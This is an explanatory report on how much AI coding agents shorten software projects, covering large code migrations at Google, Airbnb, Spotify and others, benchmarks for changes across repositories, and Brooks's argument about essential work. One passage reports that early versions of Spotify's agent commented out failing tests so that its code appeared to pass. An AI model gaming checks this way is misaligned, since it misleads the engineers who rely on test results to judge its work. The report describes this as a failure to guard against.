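# Where AI coding assistants speed up software projects and where they do not

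## How software projects are organised and what AI coding tools do

AI coding assistants are programs that write and change computer code using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first to reach a wide audience, GitHub Copilot, appeared in June 2022 and completed lines of code that a programmer had begun. Its successors in 2026 take a written description of a task, work on it for minutes or hours, and return a complete change. On many tasks they produce code far faster than a person could. It is harder to say how much sooner a whole project finishes, because the people on it also decide what the software should do, divide up the work, check one another's changes and wait for one another.

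### Services and the teams that own them

The software behind a bank or an online shop usually consists of many programs. A program that runs separately and does one job in the larger system is called a service. In an online shop, one service might keep the customer accounts while another takes payments, and the two exchange messages over a network. arc42's *microservice architecture*, a reference page on software design, describes the usual arrangement. Each service covers one business capability, and one team owns it. Other services can access its data only through its contract, a fixed description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns.

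The advantage of this arrangement is that a team that owns its service can change it and release it the next day without asking anyone else. It becomes a disadvantage when a change affects several services, because their owners then have to coordinate. *Microservice Architecture pattern*, another design reference, lists among its goals a low likelihood of having to change services "in lockstep", on the grounds that this reduces productivity.

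In software, a dependency means that one piece of work cannot start, finish or be released until another person, team or service has done something. Coordination is the communicating, agreeing and waiting that dependencies require.

### One feature from idea to users

Suppose the customers of an online shop keep asking for a way to download their invoices. The first step is product design, which means deciding what the software should do, for whom, and how it should behave. For example, somebody has to decide whether customers can download invoices from five years ago, and who may see the invoices when a company has one account and six employees. The next step is planning, which means splitting the work into pieces, ordering and assigning them, and estimating when they will be done.

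*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes what typically happens next. The code is kept in a repository, which stores the files and a record of every past change. On a platform such as GitHub, the team writes up the task as an issue, an entry where people discuss and agree on the requirements, and then assigns it to a developer. The developer opens a branch, a private copy of the code, so that unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. The developer then groups related edits into commits, each of which has a short description and can be undone.

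Along the way, the developer runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Tests take minutes and need no human attention, but they only cover the cases somebody thought to write down. When the tests pass, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues must review before it joins the shared code. A reviewer may ask for revisions. Once the reviewer is satisfied, either the reviewer or the developer merges the change.

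Customers don't see the change until the team releases the new version, which means packaging the code under a version number and putting it into service. Companies often release to a small share of users first, so that a fault harms few people. If the shop releases every second Thursday, an invoice button that is ready the Friday after a release waits almost two weeks.

### Three generations of tools

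Demirer and colleagues sort the tools into three generations by how much a developer has to be present.

The first AI coding tools were autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines as the developer types. The developer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and still decides which file to open and what the change should achieve. Chatbots arrived a few months after Copilot, an autocomplete tool, and developers began asking them about unfamiliar code or copying their answers into files by hand.

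Coding agents arrived in early 2025. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), and OpenAI's Codex followed shortly afterwards. In what Demirer and colleagues call synchronous mode, the developer watches the agent's edits as they appear, approves or rejects them, and remains responsible for fitting them into the rest of the code.

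The third generation works unattended. GitHub introduced its version on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns an issue to the agent as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a rented machine in a data centre, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits in a draft pull request. It then notifies the developer, who can merge the result, ask for changes or discard it. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from code completion by this ability to go from a task description to a complete pull request.

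The table shows which parts of the work each generation takes over, following the scheme of Demirer and colleagues.

| Tool | Lines of code | Whole files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Speeds up the developer | No role | No role | No role |
| Agent beside the developer | Writes them; developer reviews | Edits them; developer reviews | Helps the developer prepare them | No role |
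| Agent working unattended | Writes them | Edits them | Produces them; a person reviews before merging | No role |

The categories in the lower two rows now overlap. Claude Code and Codex can work either way, and a developer may supervise one task closely while leaving another to run unattended. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses only two classes, assistants inside the code editor and autonomous agents.

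The last column is also a simplification, and probably one that is becoming outdated. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, sorted requests to Codex by purpose and found that people also use it to understand existing systems, configure environments and manage repositories. OpenAI staff, one of the groups in the data, also use it for planning and communication. In a case from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. So an agent can do the work leading up to a release, though in this case a person still decided whether to go ahead.

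### What agents can do in late 2026

Estimates of how large a task an agent can handle vary widely with the kind of task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% horizon as the time a person takes to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the AI succeeds about half the time on work that takes a person two hours, regardless of how long the AI takes.

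In METR's original measurements, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

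OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, estimates how often agents succeed at research tasks that the company's staff delegate to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

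Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the company data as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what agents do in practice. Naam calculates that, if agents must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the length of task they can complete is 33 times longer when extrapolated from METR's benchmark than when observed inside OpenAI. Naam puts the internal figure at only about 12 minutes. Some of this gap probably reflects the work more than the agent, because a benchmark task comes with full instructions and a checkable answer, and a request from a colleague often has neither. This is a reason to expect uneven results across a software project, where only some steps resemble a benchmark task.

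People are giving AI coding tools bigger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The figure doesn't show how many of these requests succeeded. In the week the researchers examined in June, about two thirds of users with business accounts never ran several agents at once, while nearly 29% of OpenAI's own staff had five or more running at some point.

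### Effort, elapsed time and speedup

A claim that a tool makes work "twice as fast" can refer to either effort or elapsed time. Effort is the hours people spend working on a project. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the project's start to its release, including waiting. Speedup is the old time divided by the new time, so a speedup of 2 means half the effort or half the elapsed time, depending on which was measured.

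In the pilot experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because the experiment compared two AI models, it does not show how people using either one would compare with people working alone. It measured effort in hours of active human work, so time a participant spent away while a long run finished would not count toward the eight.

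Suppose the developer needs six hours to write the invoice button, the pull request waits two days for a reviewer, and the release goes out on the second Thursday. With an agent, writing the button takes one hour. The company saves five hours of effort, which the developer can spend on something else, but customers still get the button on the same Thursday.

Elapsed time can also fall without a reduction in effort. Two developers who split a job and work side by side may spend as many hours in total as one would have spent alone, and still finish days earlier.

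Agent running time is easy to confuse with both the hours people work and the time a project takes. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, or about 46 hours in every 24. That figure measures neither the hours people worked nor how much sooner anything was finished.

An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, contains a similar warning. Researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to lag behind these increases because research has many potential bottlenecks, which are steps that could limit the output of the whole process. Demirer and colleagues found such a lag in public code on GitHub, where AI tools raised the number of commits much more than the number of releases.

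### An invented example: one field in 12 services

The invoice button involved one service. A change involving many services can stall at more points, and a made-up example will help keep track of those points.

A hypothetical company wants to record a "customer region" for each customer. The field is simple, just a short piece of text such as "North" or "South", but 12 services handle customer data, and four teams own those services. The service that holds the accounts has to store the region, the payment service may need it to work out tax, and the reporting service has to group sales by it. Before anyone writes code, the teams must agree on what a region is and what to do about existing customers who don't have one.

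The project takes 60 working days from start to release:

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Design and agreement | 10 |
| Planning | 5 |
| Implementation, 2 days for each of 12 services | 24 |
| Review | 9 |
| Waiting for other teams and staged release | 12 |
| Total | 60 |

The invented company completes the steps one after another, and within implementation it builds the services one at a time. Real teams would overlap some of this work, but the example leaves that out so that each day belongs to exactly one step and a day saved in any step shortens the whole project by a day.

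The 60 days measure elapsed time, not how many people were working each day. Effort could be spread very unevenly across them. A design meeting might occupy people from all four teams for an afternoon, while on some of the 12 waiting days perhaps nobody works on the project at all. Implementation is the largest single item and the work that coding agents most obviously do. The other 36 days are spent agreeing, planning, reviewing, waiting and releasing.

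## Mechanical changes across many services

Implementation takes 24 of the invented company's 60 days. How much agents can shorten it depends on how much of the work is mechanical. A code change is mechanical when the intended result is already settled and a compiler, tests or a fixed rule can check most of the work. A compiler turns code into a runnable program and rejects code that contradicts itself, such as a call to a function that no longer exists.

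So people must agree on the result of a planned change before the work starts, and a machine must be able to check most of the individual edits for correctness.

### Four examples

Renaming a function is easy to specify and check. The developer only has to give the new name, and in many programming languages the compiler rejects the program if any code still uses the old one. Names in a service's contract are harder to check. If the accounts service renames a field in its contract, its own code still compiles, but services that request the old field fail when they run.

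Upgrading a library, a package of ready-made code that a program relies on, is usually mechanical too. The program should behave as it did before, so the existing tests can check the result, though a few decisions may remain. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google replaced Joda Time, a library for handling dates, with the one built into Java. Many of the old types had a direct counterpart, but the type for an interval between two moments had none. Google chose a substitute and included it in the model's instructions, which made replacing the interval type as mechanical as replacing the others.

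The customer region field passes the first test once the four teams have agreed on what to record. Checking it takes more work than checking an upgrade, because no compiler checks all 12 services at once. Somebody has to write a test that creates a customer in the first service and looks for the region in the last. If the payment service uses the region to work out tax, somebody also has to supply the tax rule.

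Suppose the online shop sells annual subscriptions and wants to give customers who cancel a refund for the months they haven't used. The formula fits on one line, and an agent can find every place that calculates a refund and replace the old formula with the new one. But if a customer who paid half price in a sale cancels after six weeks, somebody has to decide whether the second month counts as used and whether to base the refund on the sale price or the full price. Until then, a test has no correct amount to compare with the program's answer. Making those decisions is product design rather than a mechanical change. If the company writes down 20 typical cases with the right refund for each, the remaining work is mechanical again.

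### How a migration runs

A migration is one planned change, such as replacing a library or a data type, repeated across a large body of code. Two papers from Google describe one in detail, the report by Nikolov and colleagues and a longer case study by Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025). Google's advertising business identified users, campaigns and other things by 32-bit numbers, which run out at 2,147,483,647, so it needed to switch to 64-bit numbers in tens of thousands of places. Google expected this to take hundreds of engineering years by hand. Developers had already migrated one ID manually, which took about two years.

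The system first finds the places to change. Google keeps its code in a single repository, and an indexing tool records which code refers to which. Starting from an ID's definition, the system collects everything that refers to it, then everything that refers to those places, and so on to a distance of five. This deliberately collects more than needs changing, so simple rules then mark some places as certain to need a change and others as certainly irrelevant. The system passes the places that certainly or probably need a change to the model and leaves the unclear ones to a developer.

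For each file, the model receives the full text, the suspect lines and a few sentences of instructions. Other migrations add worked examples. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how Airbnb moved its tests from the Enzyme library to React Testing Library. Engineers put hand-written conversions and good tests from the same project into the prompt. In that migration, choosing the right related files mattered more than wording the prompt well.

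The system then runs six automatic checks, ordered from least to most computation. The first three discard a file if the model returned nothing, changed only the spacing or produced code that doesn't parse. In the fourth, the model checks whether its own edit was necessary. The last two compile the code and run the tests.

In the version Ziftci and colleagues describe, a file that fails goes to a developer. Nikolov and colleagues describe a toolkit that returns the error message to the model and asks for a repair. Airbnb relied heavily on such retries. Many simple and medium files passed within 10 attempts, and engineers let the hardest ones go through 50 to 100 attempts.

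Finally, developers group the edited files into changes, look through them and send each one to the team that owns the code. The ID migration produced 595 changes, which went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. The website builder Wix found that a pull request needing review from five teams tended to sit unread, so it began naming one owner for every change. With that and other fixes, Wix fully merged 60% of its migrations within two weeks.

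In Google's system, engineers fixed the order of the steps and the model mostly wrote edits, so it wasn't a coding agent in the sense used so far. Nikolov and colleagues found that letting the model plan was often unnecessary and made the system more complicated. A migration still requires finding, editing, testing and repairing code, but by the summer of 2026 engineers at the software company Asana didn't have to program those steps. They made the same move as Airbnb, from Enzyme to React Testing Library, by running up to four Codex agents at a time, each in a different directory. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) prints the whole prompt, which is five sentences long. The engineers checked progress each morning and evening. They also tried tracked tickets, running notes and extra sub-agents, but almost all of these made the results worse.

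### Why repetition helps

A migration repeats the same kind of edit, so a lesson from one file applies to hundreds. Airbnb's first full run converted 75% of nearly 3,500 test files in four hours. Engineers then picked five to ten files that failed in the same way, adjusted the prompt until those passed, and reran the migration on all the remaining files. Four days of this brought the total to 97%. They finished the last hundred or so by hand in another week, starting from the model's failed attempts.

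Each piece is also small. Airbnb estimated 1.5 years of engineering time for the whole job, or less than an hour per file, which is well within the time horizons METR measures. Existing code provides examples to imitate, and Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that agents perform measurably worse in the company's more fragmented codebases. Developers also seem to want this kind of help. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 developers, and highly repetitive editing was among the reasons they gave for trying an assistant.

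### What the older tools left over

Programs that rewrite code by fixed rules are much older than language models. A typical one parses the code into a tree, looks for a pattern and replaces it. It takes little compute and always produces the same output for the same code.

Spotify had used such scripts for years across thousands of components, and since mid-2024 they have produced about half of its pull requests, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). But developers can write the same thing in many ways, and each variant needs its own rule. Spotify's script for updating Java libraries, a simple task in principle, grew to more than 20,000 lines. According to InfoQ's *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (2026), a report on a conference talk, scripts had cut a migration from nearly a year to less than a week for 70% of the company's components. The other 30% had too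 many edge cases, and migrations stayed unfinished. Spotify built its own agent, Honk, to handle these cases.

Uber had the opposite experience. *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (Mishra and Vejju, 2026) describes moving over 75,000 test classes to a new version of the testing library JUnit in four months. The engineers changed about 1.25 million lines with a rule-based tool, OpenRewrite. They tried generative AI on several files at once, without success, and ended up using it only to debug failures. OpenRewrite skipped any file with a construct the rules didn't cover. After each run, the engineers looked at the build failures and wrote more rules. In their account, AI played a minor part, although Gergely lists the project in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, as an example of a fast migration with AI.

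Google had judged rules infeasible for a similar JUnit migration because there were too many edge cases. Uber may have reached a different conclusion partly because OpenRewrite already had a set of JUnit rules that Uber only had to extend. Where a good set of rules exists, it makes sense to run it first and give an agent the files the rules can't handle.

### What the companies report

In the largest case, Amazon used its own assistant to move tens of thousands of applications to a newer version of Java. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* puts the saving at more than 4,500 years of development work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in a statement reproduced by the developer Simon Willison that an upgrade had typically taken 50 developer-days by hand and now took a few hours. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a single data migration.

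| Migration | Size | Share done by AI | Time saved | Basis of the comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, longer IDs | 595 changes | 69% of edited characters | 50% | Three developers' estimate against earlier manual work | Ziftci and colleagues |
| Google, JUnit | 5,359 files | 87% of its code committed unchanged | No figure; took 3 months | None | Nikolov and colleagues |
| Google, Joda Time | Small groups of files | No figure | 89% | Technical leads' estimates for a set of changes | Nikolov and colleagues |
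| Airbnb, Enzyme | About 3,500 files | 97% of files | 6 weeks instead of 1.5 years | Company estimate of manual work | Covey-Brandt |
| Amazon, Java | Tens of thousands of applications | 79% of generated changes shipped unchanged | Hours instead of 50 days each | A day or more per library | AWS; Jassy, in Willison |
| Spotify, several | Over 1,500 pull requests | Agent wrote all of these | 60–90% | Writing the code by hand | Spotify |
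| Spotify, datasets | 240 pull requests | Agent wrote all of these | 10 engineering weeks | Company estimate of manual work | Spotify |
| Asana, Enzyme | Over 3,000 files | No figure | 1.5 weeks of work instead of 5 years | Old pace of a low-priority project | Asana; Gergely |

Every row comes from the company that did the work, and Amazon and Spotify sell the tools they describe. None ran a controlled comparison. The figures for manual work are estimates, and they differ enormously.

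Airbnb and Asana both replaced Enzyme with the same tool, but their estimates of the manual work differ widely. Asana estimated that migrating by hand would cost about $6 million. It multiplied a generous time per file by the number of files and an hourly rate, then added some related work. Spread over 3,000 files, that is $2,000 each, or about 13 hours for an engineer who costs $300,000 a year. Airbnb's estimate works out at about 50 minutes per file. Some of the gap is real, because Asana's figure includes better test coverage and other cleanup, and Asana had already converted many of its easiest files. But most of it probably comes from how the two companies estimated. OpenAI, whose agents Asana used, presents the case as five years of expected work done in about two weeks. An Asana manager told Gergely that the five years was how long the low-priority project would have taken to finish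 at its old pace, not the amount of labor it needed.

Asana's speedup in effort is still more than 40-fold against a less generous baseline. At Airbnb's manual rate, 3,000 files would have taken one engineer about 15 months, while Asana spent a week and a half of engineering time. Airbnb's own figures give a 13-fold speedup, with models about a year and a half older.

Amazon's numbers are at least consistent. At 250 working days a year, 4,500 years covers 22,500 upgrades of 50 days each, which fits "tens of thousands". AWS estimated the saving from the number of libraries it migrated, assuming that each typically takes a developer a day or more. A developer who has upgraded the same library in nine applications will be much quicker with the tenth, so the true saving is probably smaller, though AWS calls its estimate conservative.

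Spotify's data migration has a different problem, because the company reported its entire estimate for the manual work as the saving. It had estimated that moving about 1,800 data pipelines by hand would take 10 engineering weeks, or only about 13 minutes each. The reported saving doesn't subtract the time its engineers spent preparing the agent's instructions, and it includes pipelines whose migration they never automated.

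Google's 50% is the lowest figure in the table and possibly the most informative, because it covers the whole job, including finding the code, reviewing it and releasing it. It is also an estimate from memory, made by three developers who had helped improve the system. The 595 changes came to 93,574 edited characters, or about 157 characters each. Typing that much takes a few minutes. Most of the two years the work used to take must have been spent finding the right places and checking the results, and a model that writes faster helps with only part of that.

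Other cases fall between these extremes. Google Cloud reports that AI made moving YouTube's machine-learning models from one framework to another 6.4 to 8 times faster. Salesforce moved a seven-year-old product onto its main platform in four months, instead of the two years estimated for a manual migration. Companies rarely publish failed migrations, and Uber's unsuccessful attempt with AI gets only a few sentences in a long article about something else. Even so, generous estimates are unlikely to explain all these results. On repetitive work with good checks, AI has cut effort by at least half, and often by much more.

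Elapsed time can fall as well. Spotify reports that its latest Java migration across backend services took three days, while such migrations used to occupy hundreds of teams for weeks or months. Spotify merges most of its automated maintenance changes without a human reviewer, which helps.

### Giving an agent every repository

Google and Uber keep most of their code in one place, but many companies give each service its own repository. An agent working in one of those repositories sees only that service's side of each contract with other services.

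In *Am I the baddie?*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a software engineer describes working for a company that makes software for road construction. The system has about 20 services, and the team had around 50 tickets, or pieces of assigned work, to close in little more than a week. With the latest models, tickets that would have taken days took hours. But the engineer could still work on only one service at a time. To get around this, the engineer made a single repository that contained all the others as submodules, which are links to separate repositories that open as ordinary folders.

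The engineer then connected the agent to the company's tickets, documentation and messages, and told it to collect everything about one large feature and turn it into design requirements. After a round of questions and answers, the agent implemented all the open tickets. The engineer hadn't run the code outside its tests, but when the company's testers tried it on the live system, ticket after ticket worked, with a few small bugs. Later, according to the post, problems that would have taken months took a day, or two days with testing.

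This is one person's account, written at the end of two exhausting weeks, and it doesn't count finished tickets or bugs. The engineer had already worked about 40 hours by the Thursday of the first week, so longer hours explain some of the output. It still makes sense that the agent helped, because other people had already written down most of what the feature should do, in tickets and messages, and the agent could see all the services that had to fit together. The post doesn't show what would have happened if the tickets had left the important questions open. The title refers to the engineer's worry that the project would leave the company with more staff than it needed.

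*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent does better with access to all the repositories it needs to change. The agent attempted 89 tasks, each requiring changes in several repositories, once with all the repositories together and once in each repository separately with the same instructions. It solved 36 tasks working together and 32 working separately, a difference that could easily be chance. Working together was better for new features, with 26 of 60 solved against 19, because the agent could consult related code. It was slightly worse for bug fixes, with 10 of 29 solved against 13. An agent confined to one repository was less likely to overlook that the repository needed a change. Working separately also took about three times as many requests to the model.

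### Benchmarks that span repositories

The full WideSWE benchmark has 120 tasks, half bug fixes and half features, which Wang and colleagues took from real changes in open-source projects. An agent solves a task only if every repository that needed a change passes all its tests, which the agent can't see. The best of seven combinations of model and tool, GPT-5.6-sol running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 42.5% of the tasks. It got at least one repository completely right in 83% of them, so in about 40% it got some repositories right but not all.

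Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CrossSWE*, used a stricter definition of a change across repositories. They ran each candidate task's tests with every combination of old and new versions, and kept the task only if every combination failed except the one in which all the repositories had changed. In one of their examples, two programs handle a user's login. Login failed because the first program merged several cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in, into one line. To fix it, the first program had to keep the cookies as a list and the second had to send each one separately, and login still failed if only one of them was changed.

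The best model in their test, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5% of the 171 tasks. The most common failure, at 44.2%, was an inconsistency between the repositories. When Chen and colleagues asked for only one side of each change, the same model succeeded 64.5% of the time. The gap is small given that a joint task requires both sides to be right. For this model, most of the difficulty seems to come from the changes themselves, with a little more from working across repositories.

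These scores are much lower than Airbnb's 97%, but the tasks are very different. Each benchmark task is a one-off, so the agent can't learn from earlier ones. It gets one attempt without human help, and hidden tests decide the result. Airbnb's system could check which tests failed and try again dozens of times. The customer region project probably falls between the two, because it makes the same change 12 times, but in services that may differ in awkward ways. Neither benchmark included Anthropic's Fable models, so the scores may also understate what was possible by late 2026.

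Even an agent that gets each service right 95% of the time has only a 54% chance (0.95^12) of getting all 12 right, if its errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, because one misunderstanding can affect every service. Either way, the company needs a check that shows which services are wrong.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could make whole systems of services run faster, using 65 tasks across seven systems. Most failures were valid changes that followed all the rules but left the system no faster, usually because the agents had not found the service that was holding up the rest. A machine could check the result, but the hard part was working out what to change, which nobody had settled beforehand.

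### How mechanical changes go wrong

Agents sometimes miss a call site, a place where code uses the thing being changed. In an example from Ziftci and colleagues, the first bit of each toy's ID in a shop's inventory shows when the toy was made, and one line of code reads that bit at position 31. When the ID grows to 64 bits, the first bit moves to position 63, so the old line still compiles but gives the wrong answer. In WideSWE, one request concerned the Go, Python and Ruby versions of the same software kit, and the agent changed only the Go version. Overlooking a necessary change, or wrongly deciding that a repository needed none, accounted for 38% of the best combination's failures.

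Services also differ in ways that nobody has written down. In Spotify's data migration, engineers first gave Honk instructions adapted from a guide for human engineers. The guide didn't specify which old field corresponded to which new one, so Honk guessed, often wrongly. The results improved once the engineers listed every pair in a table. Teams at Spotify write one of the three kinds of pipeline in very different styles, and the engineers couldn't produce workable instructions for it, so they gave up on automating it for the time being. Where a field called for judgment, they told Honk to leave it unchanged and add a comment for the owners.

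Duplicated code causes problems more slowly. An agent tends to copy the patterns it finds, and Asana's engineers noticed that it copied awkward ones too. Some of their recent internal documents misled the agents by still recommending Enzyme, the library the engineers were trying to remove. During the Joda Time migration, Google gave its model a set of shared conversion functions so that it wouldn't keep writing new ones. Without shared functions, the customer region project could end up with 12 slightly different functions that work out a region from an address. All of them might pass their tests, but the next person to change the rule would have to find all 12.

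Weak tests are the most serious of these problems because they can make the second requirement for a mechanical change look satisfied when it isn't. Early versions of Spotify's agent commented out failing tests, so the code appeared to pass. In the data migration, most repositories had hardly any automated tests, so the owning teams had to check the changes by hand. Google had a subtler problem, because a test that uses the ID number 1 passes whether or not the code can handle 64-bit numbers. Google therefore instructed the model to use IDs above ten billion in the tests.

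An agent can also write tests that repeat its own mistake. In one WideSWE task, two programs had to exchange structured information about an error. The agent made both programs exchange plain text instead, and wrote tests that expected plain text. The programs were consistent with each other, and the new tests passed. Wang and colleagues found the mistake only because they ran hidden tests that the agent hadn't written.

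## Deciding what to build: requirements, design and planning

People have to agree on what a customer region is before adding one to 12 services becomes a mechanical change. The hypothetical company spends 15 days, a quarter of its project, on such questions, with 10 days for design and agreement and 5 for planning. Writing code faster doesn't shorten this work, so AI tools can save time here only by helping people reach decisions sooner.

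### Four kinds of decision

Requirements describe what users need. In the invented company, sales managers asked for the region so they could compare the North with the South, and accountants asked for it so they could charge the right tax. One customer, a building firm, has its head office in the North and takes all its deliveries in the South. The sales managers count it as northern because a northern salesperson looks after it, but its tax depends on where the goods go. One field can't serve both groups, and nothing in the code would reveal the problem, so somebody has to ask each group what it means by a region.

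Product design means deciding how the software should behave, given those needs. Suppose the company bases the region on the delivery address, and the sales managers accept this. If a customer moves from the North to the South in June, the company must decide whether that customer's sales from January to May stay in the North. It must also decide how to handle the many old records that have no delivery address. It could guess from the billing address, which fills the reports at once but puts some customers in the wrong region, or ask customers the next time they log in, which is more accurate but leaves the reports half empty for months.

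Technical design settles how the parts fit together. The accounts service is the obvious place to store the region, which makes its team responsible for keeping the value correct. But the payment service needs the region at every checkout. If it queries the accounts service each time, it gets the current value, but customers can't pay while the accounts service is down. If it keeps its own copy, payments continue, but a customer who has just moved may pay the wrong tax for a while.

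Planning decides the order of the work, who does it and when. The accounts service has to store the region before any other service can read it, and someone has to take responsibility for adding the region to the old records before the first sales report goes out. All four teams also need to fit their share of the work into schedules that are already full.

People can't always make these decisions in order. The team that owns the reporting service may discover that it kept only monthly totals for past years, so nobody can break down old sales by region. The product designers then have to reconsider a decision they thought was final.

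### Brooks's argument

The computer scientist Fred Brooks made the best-known argument that the work of deciding what to build limits how much any tool can help. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, he predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Bennett (2026) applies the argument to language models in *Let's talk about LLMs*.

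It begins by dividing the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in the software itself, and accidental ones, which come from how people produce software today and could in principle disappear. Bennett gives memory management as an example of an accidental difficulty. Some programming languages make the programmer reserve and release memory by hand, but others do it automatically, so a person doesn't inherently have to do it.

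Brooks then claims that the hard part of building software is "the specification, design, and testing of this conceptual construct", meaning the interlocking ideas behind a program. Writing those ideas as code, and checking that the code matches them, is the accidental part. In the customer region project, the essential part is deciding what happens when a customer moves, while writing that decision into 12 services is accidental.

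The last premise concerns a, the accidental share of all effort. A tool that eliminates all accidental work reduces total effort by a factor of 1/(1 − a). A tenfold reduction therefore requires an accidental share of at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was that large. Bennett suspects it is far smaller today and would be surprised if removing all of it even doubled productivity in many mature kinds of programming. A gain of less than double implies an accidental share below one half.

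The migrations with the largest savings can fit this argument. Airbnb's 13-fold speedup would require at least 92% of the original work to have been accidental, which is believable for replacing one testing library with another, because the engineers knew what the result should be before they started. Brooks was writing about software development as a whole, where people rarely know that much at the start.

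Bennett also cites an older scheduling rule of Brooks's, which gives a third of the time on a software task to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. If coding took no time at all, the speedup would be only 1.2 times. This probably understates what agents can remove, because they now also do much of the checking that code does what the programmer meant. That checking is part of testing, and Brooks counted it as accidental. If agents eliminated all the coding and half the testing, the speedup would be about 1.7 times, still far less than tenfold.

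Bennett builds web applications that store their data in databases, and spends most of the time talking to people about what software they need, writing a first specification, splitting it into pieces, and testing prototypes with them. Bennett points out that 20 years ago Rails, a toolkit for building websites, could already generate the skeleton of such an application from a description of its data, impressive as this looks when an AI assistant does it.

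### Whether models do some of the essential work

The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on whether language models help with only the accidental part. Bennett compares them to what Brooks called automatic programming, which is generating a program from a statement of what it must do. Somebody still has to write that statement. On this view, much of the skill of using a language model is specifying and designing software in a form that fits into a prompt.

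However, earlier reports from some developers suggest that AI can do design work. In a discussion on LessWrong in early 2025, one person whose only previous programming was a beginner's exercise in Python described building complete web applications with AI. Someone with that background would hardly know how to divide an application into parts or organise its database, so the model must have done most of the technical design. A developer who builds prototypes wrote that they had been bad at designing interfaces until Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, solved the problem. Interface design is part of product design, which Brooks would have called essential.

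Bennett expects people without technical knowledge to get something obviously unfit for its purpose or, worse, something that seems to work until its faults appear much later. The beginner's account doesn't show whether he is right, because it doesn't cover how well the applications worked over time. It is evidence against the idea that models only translate finished specifications into code.

Many design questions have a usual answer. Most people want the newest invoice at the top of the list, and there are well-known ways to store passwords safely. A model that has learned from a lot of existing software can supply these answers without being asked, which saves people thought. But other answers are facts about one company, such as whether its sales managers count a building firm by its head office or its deliveries. An agent may find such an answer in old tickets or messages, as the agent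 at the road-construction company did when it turned them into design requirements. If nobody wrote the answer down, the agent can at best notice that the question is open and ask.

This may be why AI coding assistants look so capable on small applications. Someone building an application for their own use knows what they want and doesn't have to consult anyone. The customer region involves four teams and at least two groups of users, and the knowledge needed for it is spread among them.

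### Checkable answers and judgment

METR's time horizons give some indication of how quickly models are improving, mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. To estimate a horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. If t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is

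p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If b = 1, for example, a model would succeed at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and at 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

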